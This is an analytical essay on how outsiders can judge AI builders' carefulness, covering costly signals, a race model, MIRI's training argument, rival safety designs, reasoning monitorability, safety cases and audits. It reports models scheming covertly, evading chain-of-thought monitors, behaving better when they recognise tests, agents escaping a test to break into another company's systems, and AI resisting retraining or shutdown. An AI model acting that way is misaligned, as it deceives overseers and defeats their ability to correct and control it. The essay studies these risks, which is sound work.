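Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two attempts by AI companies to show that they were acting responsibly. OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in 2023. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product.

"Decoding Intentions" describes the GPT-4 system card as useful to researchers but less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, but it was so popular that competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. An outsider who looked only at the system card would have missed how OpenAI's other decisions affected the rest of the industry.

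They counted Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their judgement that Anthropic was showing it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a race, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in one, because the delay ended after a competitor released its product. It is also hard to say how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. Nobody knew before ChatGPT how popular a chatbot could be, so the sacrifice probably looks larger in hindsight than it did at the time.

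Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out in October 2023. According to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner later said Altman had also lied to other directors to get her off the board. She added that the board was already talking seriously about firing him.

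Altman disputes part of this. The Decoder, drawing on a New Yorker article, reports that he called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and saw the discussions as normal boardroom debate. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought that the paper was only a pretext and that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint directors who agreed with him. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him.

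A chief executive could reasonably object to a director publicly praising a competitor while regulators were investigating the company. Even so, how a company treats an inconvenient critic is better evidence of its commitment to safety than a system card, because the company has to give something up to tolerate the critic. In this case, the people involved disagree about what happened, so the evidence is hard to interpret.

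### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

A larger sacrifice came in 2026, when Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the company insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and wouldn't let a supplier decide which operations were acceptable.

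Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. This threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and business from companies that sell to the military. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions of dollars, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

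Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had been retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and a government lawyer said the Pentagon would finish removing it by 30 September.

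On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but based its decision on what the company did, whatever its reasons. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing in a passage reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

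The refusal is much stronger evidence than a speech. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, perhaps after a short protest. Anthropic may also have gained goodwill among customers and staff who opposed those uses, and an outsider would have to subtract that gain from the loss. The relevant loss is the one Anthropic expected when it refused, which may have been larger or smaller than its actual loss.

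The refusal is also fairly narrow evidence. Both restrictions limited what a customer could do with Claude. A company could keep them at great expense and still test its own models badly or withdraw other pledges. Outsiders do learn that Anthropic will give up money for at least some of its stated principles, which makes it more likely, though far from certain, that it would delay a dangerous model.

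The reward for breaking a promise can also grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two main difficulties they identify apply to companies as well. The first, which they call the "power shift" problem, is that an aggressive state could behave well until it had an overwhelming advantage, because the eventual gains would be worth the wait. Similarly, if a careless company thought that looking trustworthy would add one percentage point to its chance of a trillion-dollar lead in AGI, it could spend nearly $10 billion on doing so and still expect to profit.

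The other difficulty, "type shift", is that the sender may change. New people may take over, or the same people may come to want something else as they get closer to power. At OpenAI, only one of the four directors who fired Altman was still on the board when he returned. A sacrifice by the old directors would have been weak evidence about the new ones.

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared act difficult or impossible for the sender. A builder could try something similar by giving an outside body control of the computers it would need for a forbidden training run. If the arrangement held, outsiders wouldn't need to know whether the builder was still sincere.

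### How a race can override sincere fear

So far, the argument has been about judging from a builder's conduct whether it is careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a situation in which teams that all fear disaster still take large risks because of their position.

Several teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

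Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. When e is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The second team has two options:

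- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which the second team values at 1 − e. Its expected utility is s(1 − e).
- If it overtakes the leader, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to make up for its lower capability. Its AI then works with just under that probability, so its expected utility is just under s − Δ.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, but above Δ/e the second team would gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and explain that at that level, winning wouldn't compensate the second team for the extra risk of cutting its own safety.

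With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.2, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The chance of disaster would then be slightly over 90%, but the second team would still prefer that to a rival's success, which it values at zero.

Reducing enmity to 0.25 raises the safety level a team can sustain to 0.4. Each team now values a rival's success at 0.75, so it would far rather lose the race than see a disaster. It could truthfully say so in public, but the chance of disaster is still 60%.

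The paper also calculates the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. If each team knows every team's capability and μ is less than e, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
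| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing enmity raises the risk in every column here. Knowing about capabilities also raises it. A leader that can see a rival just behind it will cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas two teams with enmity of 0.5 that know nothing about their positions will both choose total safety.

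The teams in the model differ only in capability. If the people in the top two teams swapped places, the new leader would take the same risk. To predict how a lab will behave, an outsider should therefore find out how close its rivals are and how much it would mind losing to them. In the model, a lab with an enmity of 0.25 and a lead of 0.25 chooses total safety. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.4 out of 1, even though its beliefs and values haven't changed. Its good conduct while it was well ahead would have given outsiders false confidence. This is one reason to take seriously Yudkowsky's requirement that an adequate project be two years ahead of everyone else.

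The model is very simple, and some of its assumptions may make racing look worse than it is. It assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit and that only the first AI matters. But if customers prefer reliable products, some precautions may help a company win. The model also assumes that teams can't make binding agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements and mergers as remedies.

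Some evidence suggests that real companies feel this pressure. Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the later model o3. One tester blamed demand for the model and called the hurry "reckless". Better tools might explain part of the difference, since six months of early testing may have taught people how to test faster. But the tester's explanation is the one the race model predicts.

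Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion from their time on OpenAI's board. Hetzner quotes their argument that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They aren't neutral, since they had lost a fight with the company's chief executive, but they had seen those incentives from inside the company.

### Problems with relying on costly acts

A company can take a costly safety measure as advertising. In the earlier example, a careless builder accepted outside testers once a reputation for care was worth $200 million. If the share of careless builders doing so rose from 5% to 20%, seeing a builder accept testers would raise the outsider's estimate that the builder is careful from 30% to only about 46%. Such measures can therefore become weaker evidence of care as safety becomes more valuable commercially.

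Outsiders can look for acts that would hurt a careless builder more than a careful one. Any rich company can pay for a safety conference, which costs the same whether or not the company's systems are safe. Letting testers publish whatever they find is much more dangerous for a company with something to hide. Some acts are also useful whatever the motive. If a company builds a good testing facility purely to impress customers, testers can still use it to find faults.

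A project with little money may be unable to send these signals. Goertzel's Novamente funded its AGI research with consulting income, so it had no chatbot revenue to give up and no money for a testing facility. Outsiders who demanded expensive signals would end up trusting large companies because they were large.

This is mostly a mistake about what a missing signal means. Suppose that among very small projects, 4% of careful ones and 0.5% of careless ones can manage some costly act. Doing it still counts in a project's favor with the full likelihood ratio of 8. If a project doesn't do it, the probability that it is careful falls only from 30% to about 29%, compared with 21% in the original example, because hardly any small project could have done it.

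People with little money can also give up other things. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, said he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by an exit agreement that restricted criticism of the company. Altman later said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But Kokotajlo had believed he would lose his, so his choice was good evidence that he valued being able to speak.

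What counts as a sacrifice depends on the kind of builder. A company loses revenue when it delays a product, while a university group that delays a paper may lose the credit to another group that publishes first. Keeping a method secret can protect a company's profits but harm an academic's career. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

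Lone researchers are even harder to judge this way, because money may hardly matter to them. The young Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI because he believed it would be good for the world, so refusing a lucrative contract would have shown very little about whether he was careful. In the community he described, researchers lost status by admitting that they weren't ready to build, which made the admission a credible signal of care even though it was only words.

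A large organisation's words may also be evidence of its conduct, if acting differently in secret would be hard. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) uses a formal model to show that states can reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative public story. An AI company with hundreds of employees who could talk to reporters might be in a similar position, since a false story about its safety work would be hard to maintain. But the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused made it more expensive for former staff to speak, which would make it easier for a company to hide a difference between its words and conduct.

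## The view that safety depends on the design, whoever builds it

Even if outsiders knew for certain that a builder was careful, its system would still do whatever its design and training made it do. A careful builder reduces the danger mostly by testing the system and holding it back if the tests go badly, so the builder's care helps only if the tests can find what is wrong.

In the earlier example, a powerful system from a careless leading lab had a 50% chance of causing harm, and one from a careful lab had a 5% chance. If both labs build the same kind of system and differ only in their testing, the careful lab's tests have to catch nine in ten dangerous systems to bring the chance down to 5%. If they catch only two in ten, the chance is still 40%, and knowing which lab is careful doesn't help an outsider much.

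People who hold this view ask what kind of system a builder is making and whether anyone knows how to make that kind safe. They can still think that builders differ, since somebody has to choose the safer design.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel blogged about his AGI project in 2010, commenters influenced by the Singularity Institute told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One said that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". They thought any AGI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone, even if its builder meant well. Goertzel later told Muehlhauser that the nasty comments came from the Institute's "zealots", not its principals.

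Goertzel called the claim the Scary Idea. He couldn't find a clear argument for it, so in his 2010 post he put one together from four premises.

| Premise, as Goertzel reconstructed it | His answer |
| --- | --- |
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, but enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
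| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into ignoring them | Doubtful, because human values have taken many forms and seem fairly robust |
| An AGI that reaches a certain level will fairly probably improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual |
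| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AGI started with a provably friendly design | Nobody knows the odds, which depend on features of AGI that experiments will reveal |

He accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true.

No builder picks a mind at random, so the premise about random minds matters less than it seems to. Goertzel made this point in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025). He expected people to start an AGI off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He also argued that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are both smarter and more caring than reptiles. But mammals evolved to look after their young, which could explain why they are more caring, and an AI has no such history. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*,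 Goertzel said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably converge on compassionate values and hadn't quite managed it.

His answer about fragile values is the weakest of the four. Human values have changed a lot, but the people who held them always needed food, company and a habitable planet. An AGI with a slightly wrong copy of those values might need none of these.

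Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. If AGI improves gradually, builders can study weak systems and correct their mistakes before anyone makes a strong one. Goertzel proposed that builders do this by making artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and working out a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He thought that waiting for certainty would also do harm, because people were dying of diseases that AGI could help cure.

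The plan depends on humanity being able to pause after the experiments produce results, yet in the same post Goertzel wrote that the human race wasn't going to halt technological progress voluntarily. The plan also requires enough time for the experiments, but he told Shapira that he still expected human-level AGI by about 2029, and that such a system could then rewrite its own code and improve faster than before.

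Goertzel didn't think anyone could supply the proof of safety his critics wanted. A proof applies to a mathematical description of a computer, while a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists may later revise. Someone would also have to turn "safety" into an exact goal, but people mostly understand such things through experience and empathy. He also strongly suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His GOLEM design might have allowed a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

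Neither side had a rigorous case. Goertzel said that Michael Anissimov, a long-time Institute staff member, had promised to write up a systematic argument for the Scary Idea but hadn't done so by 2012. Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute should have written a formal argument for its main positions years earlier. But Goertzel was planning to build the kind of system they disagreed about, so the lack of a rigorous argument on either side was a bigger problem for him than for people who wanted to wait.

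The critics could also have asked for less than proof. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls for an architecture "that can at least be aligned with some end goal" and a solid formal understanding of why anyone should be confident in it. Someone can agree with Goertzel that certainty is impossible and still think a builder should be able to explain why its system will probably be safe.

Goertzel has since looked for part of a proof himself, although he titled a 2024 post "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". He told Shapira he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its goals. He convinced himself that a system well above human level could do so with high probability, because it could simulate a change before making it. He couldn't show the same for a system only just at human level, so the first AGIs, which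 his critics were worried about, would have no such guarantee. He said that relying on a mix of theory and practice was intellectually unsatisfying but seemed to be the real situation.

### MIRI's argument about training

The modern version of the argument is about how companies train AI, so it doesn't depend on random minds. To make a system like ChatGPT, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, score its outputs, and keep changing the numbers to improve the scores. They don't write goals into the system. MIRI's essay *The Problem* describes AIs made this way as "grown" rather than designed.

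An AI's score in training depends only on what it does. Suppose one AI wants what its developers want, and another wants something else but has learned which behaviour scores well. Both could get full marks, so good behaviour in training is about equally likely from either AI, and the developers can't tell from it which one they have. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to food until people invented junk food.

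Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, consider AI systems that could automate large scientific projects. Such a project succeeds only if it reaches a certain outcome despite new obstacles of many kinds. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI able to keep overcoming these obstacles will be well described as pursuing goals, and that current methods would give it unintended and catastrophic ones. People trying to retrain an AI with the wrong goal or switch it off would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

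MIRI doesn't expect testing to solve this, because an AI's behavior when it has no chance of seizing power can't show what it would do if it had one. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

The argument gives good reasons to think that training could produce the wrong goals and that tests could miss them. It is much less convincing about how often this will happen. Developers choose what to train an AI on, look for bad results and train it again, whereas evolution involved no such planning. Goertzel also points out that training influences how language models behave, which he takes as a hint that AIs can learn values. MIRI answers that an AI can behave well whenever that is convenient without having those values.

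An experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

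That is a large improvement from a fairly simple method, and it is evidence against the view that training can't reduce deception. But rare serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that models may behave better in tests because they recognise them as tests. MIRI worries about an AI that has learned to do this.

The two sides also disagree about how well a safety method will carry over to stronger systems. Suppose 20 things differ between the strongest AI that developers can safely test and the first one that could do irreversible harm. The later system might have more information about its own training, for example, or work with less supervision. If the method has a 99% chance of still working despite each difference, and the chances are independent, it has an 82% chance of working despite all 20. At 95% each, the overall chance is 36%. People who agree about every experiment so far could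 still disagree about which of these figures is closer to the truth.

Gradual progress would help because developers could test the method after each change and repair it when it failed. It would help least with changes that make the AI better at hiding failures.

### Builders who say their design is safer

If MIRI is right about current training, the most useful thing to know about a builder is whether it uses a different method. Goertzel says he does. His Hyperon project combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and he says his team is designing it for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency. He thinks this makes a good outcome more likely than it would be with designs that pursue a narrow reward, such as predicting the next word or maximising a company's profit, though he doesn't claim it guarantees safety.

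Goertzel's team has put a prototype agent called OmegaClaw on GitHub. It combines a language model with a symbolic memory of what it has done and why, and it can rewrite its own code. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, the agent sometimes misunderstood its user and did the wrong thing, and it occasionally disabled itself with a bad change to its code. The developers then had it try changes on a clone first. Goertzel recommended this kind of learning by experiment in 2010, and here it led to a sensible precaution.

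But the experiments hadn't yet tested Goertzel's main safety claim. The agent still depended on an ordinary language model for much of its ability, and his team hadn't finished adding the goal system that was supposed to make it compassionate. Goertzel said these agents weren't clever enough to be dangerous, except in the ways that language models already are. He thought teaching an AI to be kind would be like bringing up a child, and not very hard. But a child inherits a capacity for kindness, and Goertzel accepts that someone would have to build the equivalent into an AI.

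Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes such a system, with a world model that predicts the results of its actions and a cost module that scores those results. The system searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Some of the costs are fixed, so developers can use them as guardrails.

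Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a task cost of 1 or a long one with a task cost of 3. If the world model predicts that the short route would injure somebody, a guardrail adds 100 to that route's cost and the robot takes the long one. But if the model fails to predict the injury, the short route's cost stays at 1 and the robot takes it. The guardrail also has to detect an injury within a world model that the AI has learned for itself, which reintroduces some of the problems with training.

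LeCun replies that engineers will improve guardrails step by step, as they did with jet engines. That is reasonable for failures that people can see and survive. In June 2025 Meta published V-JEPA 2, a world model, trained on video, that let robot arms plan simple movements such as picking up objects. It is evidence that part of LeCun's design can work, but it doesn't show that guardrails would work in a much more capable system.

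Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build AI without goals. He and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would take no actions of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

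Someone could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Companies also want AIs that do things, so Bengio proposes using the Scientist AI as a guard, which would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio's design addresses MIRI's argument more directly than LeCun's guardrails do, because it tries to avoid giving the AI goals at all. But the 2025 paper is mainly a research plan, and it is hard to know whether a very capable predictor trained on real data would stay free of goals.

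Elon Musk's proposal is the least convincing. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be good for humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without. xAI has since released several versions of its Grok model, but ordinary use of a chatbot can't show whether curiosity would restrain a superintelligence. An AI that found people interesting could still experiment on them, or keep only a few. Honesty would still be useful, since people could ask an honest AI about its plans.

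Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company promised in its launch statement to develop safety and capability together and to avoid short-term commercial pressure. These promises are more about incentives than design. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares about sentient life. He thought that caring about others might come from modelling them with the same machinery one uses to model oneself, because that is efficient. But it is possible to model someone's feelings well without caring about them, as a con artist does. Sutskever's suggestion leaves open how to train an AI to care about what it understands, and neither the launch statement nor the interview includes a technical design that outsiders could test.

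### Features an outsider can check

Outsiders can't look inside an AI and confirm that its goals are good, but they can more easily find out whether a bad goal would do a lot of damage in that kind of system.

One feature to look for is whether the system pursues goals over long tasks. MIRI considers solving problems over a long period essentially the same as goal-directed behavior. A program that translates a page and stops has little opportunity to work towards anything else, while an agent that runs for days with access to a company's computers has far more.

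This is fairly easy to check because companies advertise it. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talked about a shift in the work people can delegate to AI. Greg Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that investors' confidence in AI depends heavily on the promise of agents that work around the clock. A builder that sincerely preferred Bengio's approach would give up that market.

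Safety depends on more than the model's design, because customers can connect a question-answering model to tools and run it in a loop. An outsider should ask what the model and the software around it can do together.

Readable reasoning is another useful feature. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A company can have people or another AI read it for signs that the model is planning to deceive someone. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

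OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to spot. Much of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and Astra was also less likely to break security rules in other tests. But good results are harder to trust when they come from a less readable model. OpenAI's 2025 work on scheming has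 the same problem, since its researchers said the results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

Part of the concern was about Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at reports that OpenAI had used "looped transformers", which run information through the same layers of a network several times, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily blame the technique for the change in Astra. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused its exit agreement, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

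Monitoring hadn't recovered by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's finding that in some tests the new model evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did. He thought monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but he didn't expect that to last.

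People who think design matters more than intentions can point to Astra. OpenAI calls readable reasoning a core goal of its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly argued for preserving it, yet the company's best model had less of it. At the launch, Pachocki said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". But the builder's character still mattered. OpenAI chose to release the model anyway, and outsiders know about the problem in such detail because OpenAI measured it and published the result. A less candid company could have sold the same design without disclosing the problem.

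To correct a system or shut it down, people need a switch, they have to notice the problem in time, and the system must not interfere with the switch. In September 2026, after its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities". An outsider could ask how long a shutdown takes, what triggers it, and whether it still works while the agent is trying to finish a task. Automatic shutdown also depends on detecting the problem, so a model that is harder to monitor may be harder to stop.

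Goertzel prefers decentralised AI, arguing that an AGI which thousands or millions of people help to govern is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals than one controlled by a single company. But if it runs on machines all over the world with no central owner, nobody may be able to switch it off. Whether decentralisation is worth that risk depends on which failure is more likely, and Goertzel is more worried about a small group controlling AGI than about the AGI itself.

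The easiest feature to check is whether a builder releases its model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model, study it without the builder's permission, and check some of the builder's claims. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Goertzel compares open AI development with open-source software, which is often safer because more people can find the faults. But a software company can fix a fault and expect most users to install the update, while someone who wants to misuse an AI will keep the old copy.

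The effect of releasing weights therefore depends heavily on what the model can do. If it is weak, the extra scrutiny is probably worth more than the ability to withdraw the model. But a builder would need to be very confident in the design before releasing the weights of a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because it can't undo the release.

### Safety cases and unfinished designs

A safety case gives outsiders more to examine than a general assurance does. It specifies the version of the system and the conditions of use, then breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs in some countries already write safety cases.

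Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 10 million tasks a year and claims that no more than two seriously harmful actions a year will get past its monitor. Its tests suggest that the agent attempts such an action once in every 100,000 tasks, or 100 times a year. The monitor misses 1% of these attempts, so the company expects one a year to get through.

A reader can now question particular steps. The test tasks may be easier than real ones, or the agent may behave better when it recognises a test. The monitor's 1% may be based on attempts that the company's staff invented, which could be easier to catch than an AI's. An outsider may need to repeat the measurements, but will at least know which ones matter.

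The example also shows why a safety case for one model doesn't cover the next. Suppose the company replaces the agent with one that attempts harmful actions half as often but is harder to monitor, and the monitor misses 10% of them. Of 50 attempts a year, five now get through. The new agent is better aligned, but the company is exposed to five times as much harm and no longer meets its own limit. If it reported only the fall in attempts, it would give outsiders the wrong impression. These figures are invented and aren't estimates for Astra.

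Builders making a safety case can use the experiments Goertzel wanted and don't need the proof he thought impossible, but they must say in advance how much evidence is enough. The main weakness of a safety case is that it covers only the failures somebody has thought of. A builder who wants to release a product also has a reason to look harder for supporting evidence than for problems.

A design that is still a plan can hardly have a safety case, because nobody can measure how often it fails or test whether its monitor works. The builder can write the desired property into the description without showing that the finished system would have it, as Goertzel did with Novamente's MaximizeFriendliness goal. Plans also change when developers discover what they can build. OpenCog, which was practical enough to start on, lacked the proof that the impractical GOLEM design might have allowed.

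Outsiders can still look for mistakes in a plan by asking whether the system would be safe if every part worked as described, and which parts depend on unsolved problems. If the plan is too vague to answer these questions, they can judge little except the people behind it. Goertzel's critics were close to that position in 2010. Two years later he told Muehlhauser that his team had implemented perhaps half of the OpenCog design, and that even the finished system would begin as "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that people would have to educate.

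## The view that every builder should be inspected alike

An aircraft maker has to show a regulator that a new design meets the same safety standards as everyone else's. The regulator doesn't ask how seriously the chief engineer takes crashes, and a sincere answer wouldn't get the aircraft approved. People who want similar rules for AI think the rules shouldn't depend on outsiders' judgements of builders, because outsiders are too poor at making them.

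Excusing builders who seem careful from inspection could easily backfire. In the earlier example, 30% of builders were careful, and 40% of the careful ones and 5% of the careless ones published a specific safety plan. If a regulator excused everyone with such a plan, 23% of the excused builders would be careless. But the exemption would be worth having, so more careless builders would pay someone to write them a plan. If the share of careless builders with a plan rose from 5% to 20%, they would make up 54% of the excused builders.

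A common rule also helps builders who want to be careful but are afraid of losing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1 could be sure of winning only with a safety level of 0.1 or less. If inspectors stop every team from going below 0.8, the rival can't win by lowering its safety any further, so the leader can choose a level of almost 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 90% to just over 10%, even though neither team's goals have changed. This assumes that inspectors can measure safety and that they reach every team, and both assumptions are doubtful.

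Inspecting builders alike can still mean inspecting some more strictly than others. A regulator can demand more from the maker of a more capable system without judging anyone's character.

### What an inspector has to check

Much of the current thinking goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), in which Brundage and colleagues asked how far AI developers make claims that other people can check. They called a developer trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence for its claims, which outsiders can judge without knowing what the developer privately thinks. An inspector can check a claim like "our monitor misses 1% of harmful actions", but not "we take safety seriously". Brundage and colleagues warned that verifiable claims were only part of trustworthy development. For example, a company could truthfully report that its system was dangerous and release it anyway.

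The maker of the coding agent from the previous section claimed that the agent attempted a seriously harmful action once in 100,000 tasks, and that its monitor missed 1% of the attempts. The table shows four ways to investigate those claims.

| What the inspector does | Access needed | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks that the company ran the test | Test logs, and a record of which version of the model it tested | An invented result, or one from an older model |
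| Repeats the test | The agent, the monitor and enough computing power | A mistake or a lucky result |
| Reads internal records | Incident reports, unpublished tests and staff interviews | Bad results that the company left out |
| Observes training | Training data, scoring rules and copies of the model saved along the way | Training that rewarded the agent for hiding what it did |

An inspector could repeat the monitor test fairly cheaply. If the inspector planted 300 harmful actions and the monitor caught them all, the inspector could be about 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1%. To be equally confident that the agent attempts harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, the inspector would need to watch it do about 300,000 tasks without any harmful attempts. Few outside bodies could pay for that, so they would have to use the company's own records or borrow its computers.

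Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest, limited assurance, comes from a few weeks' work on one system. The auditors use several versions of the model through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and see a small amount of private information. They could repeat some tests, but would have little chance of finding a bad result the company had withheld.

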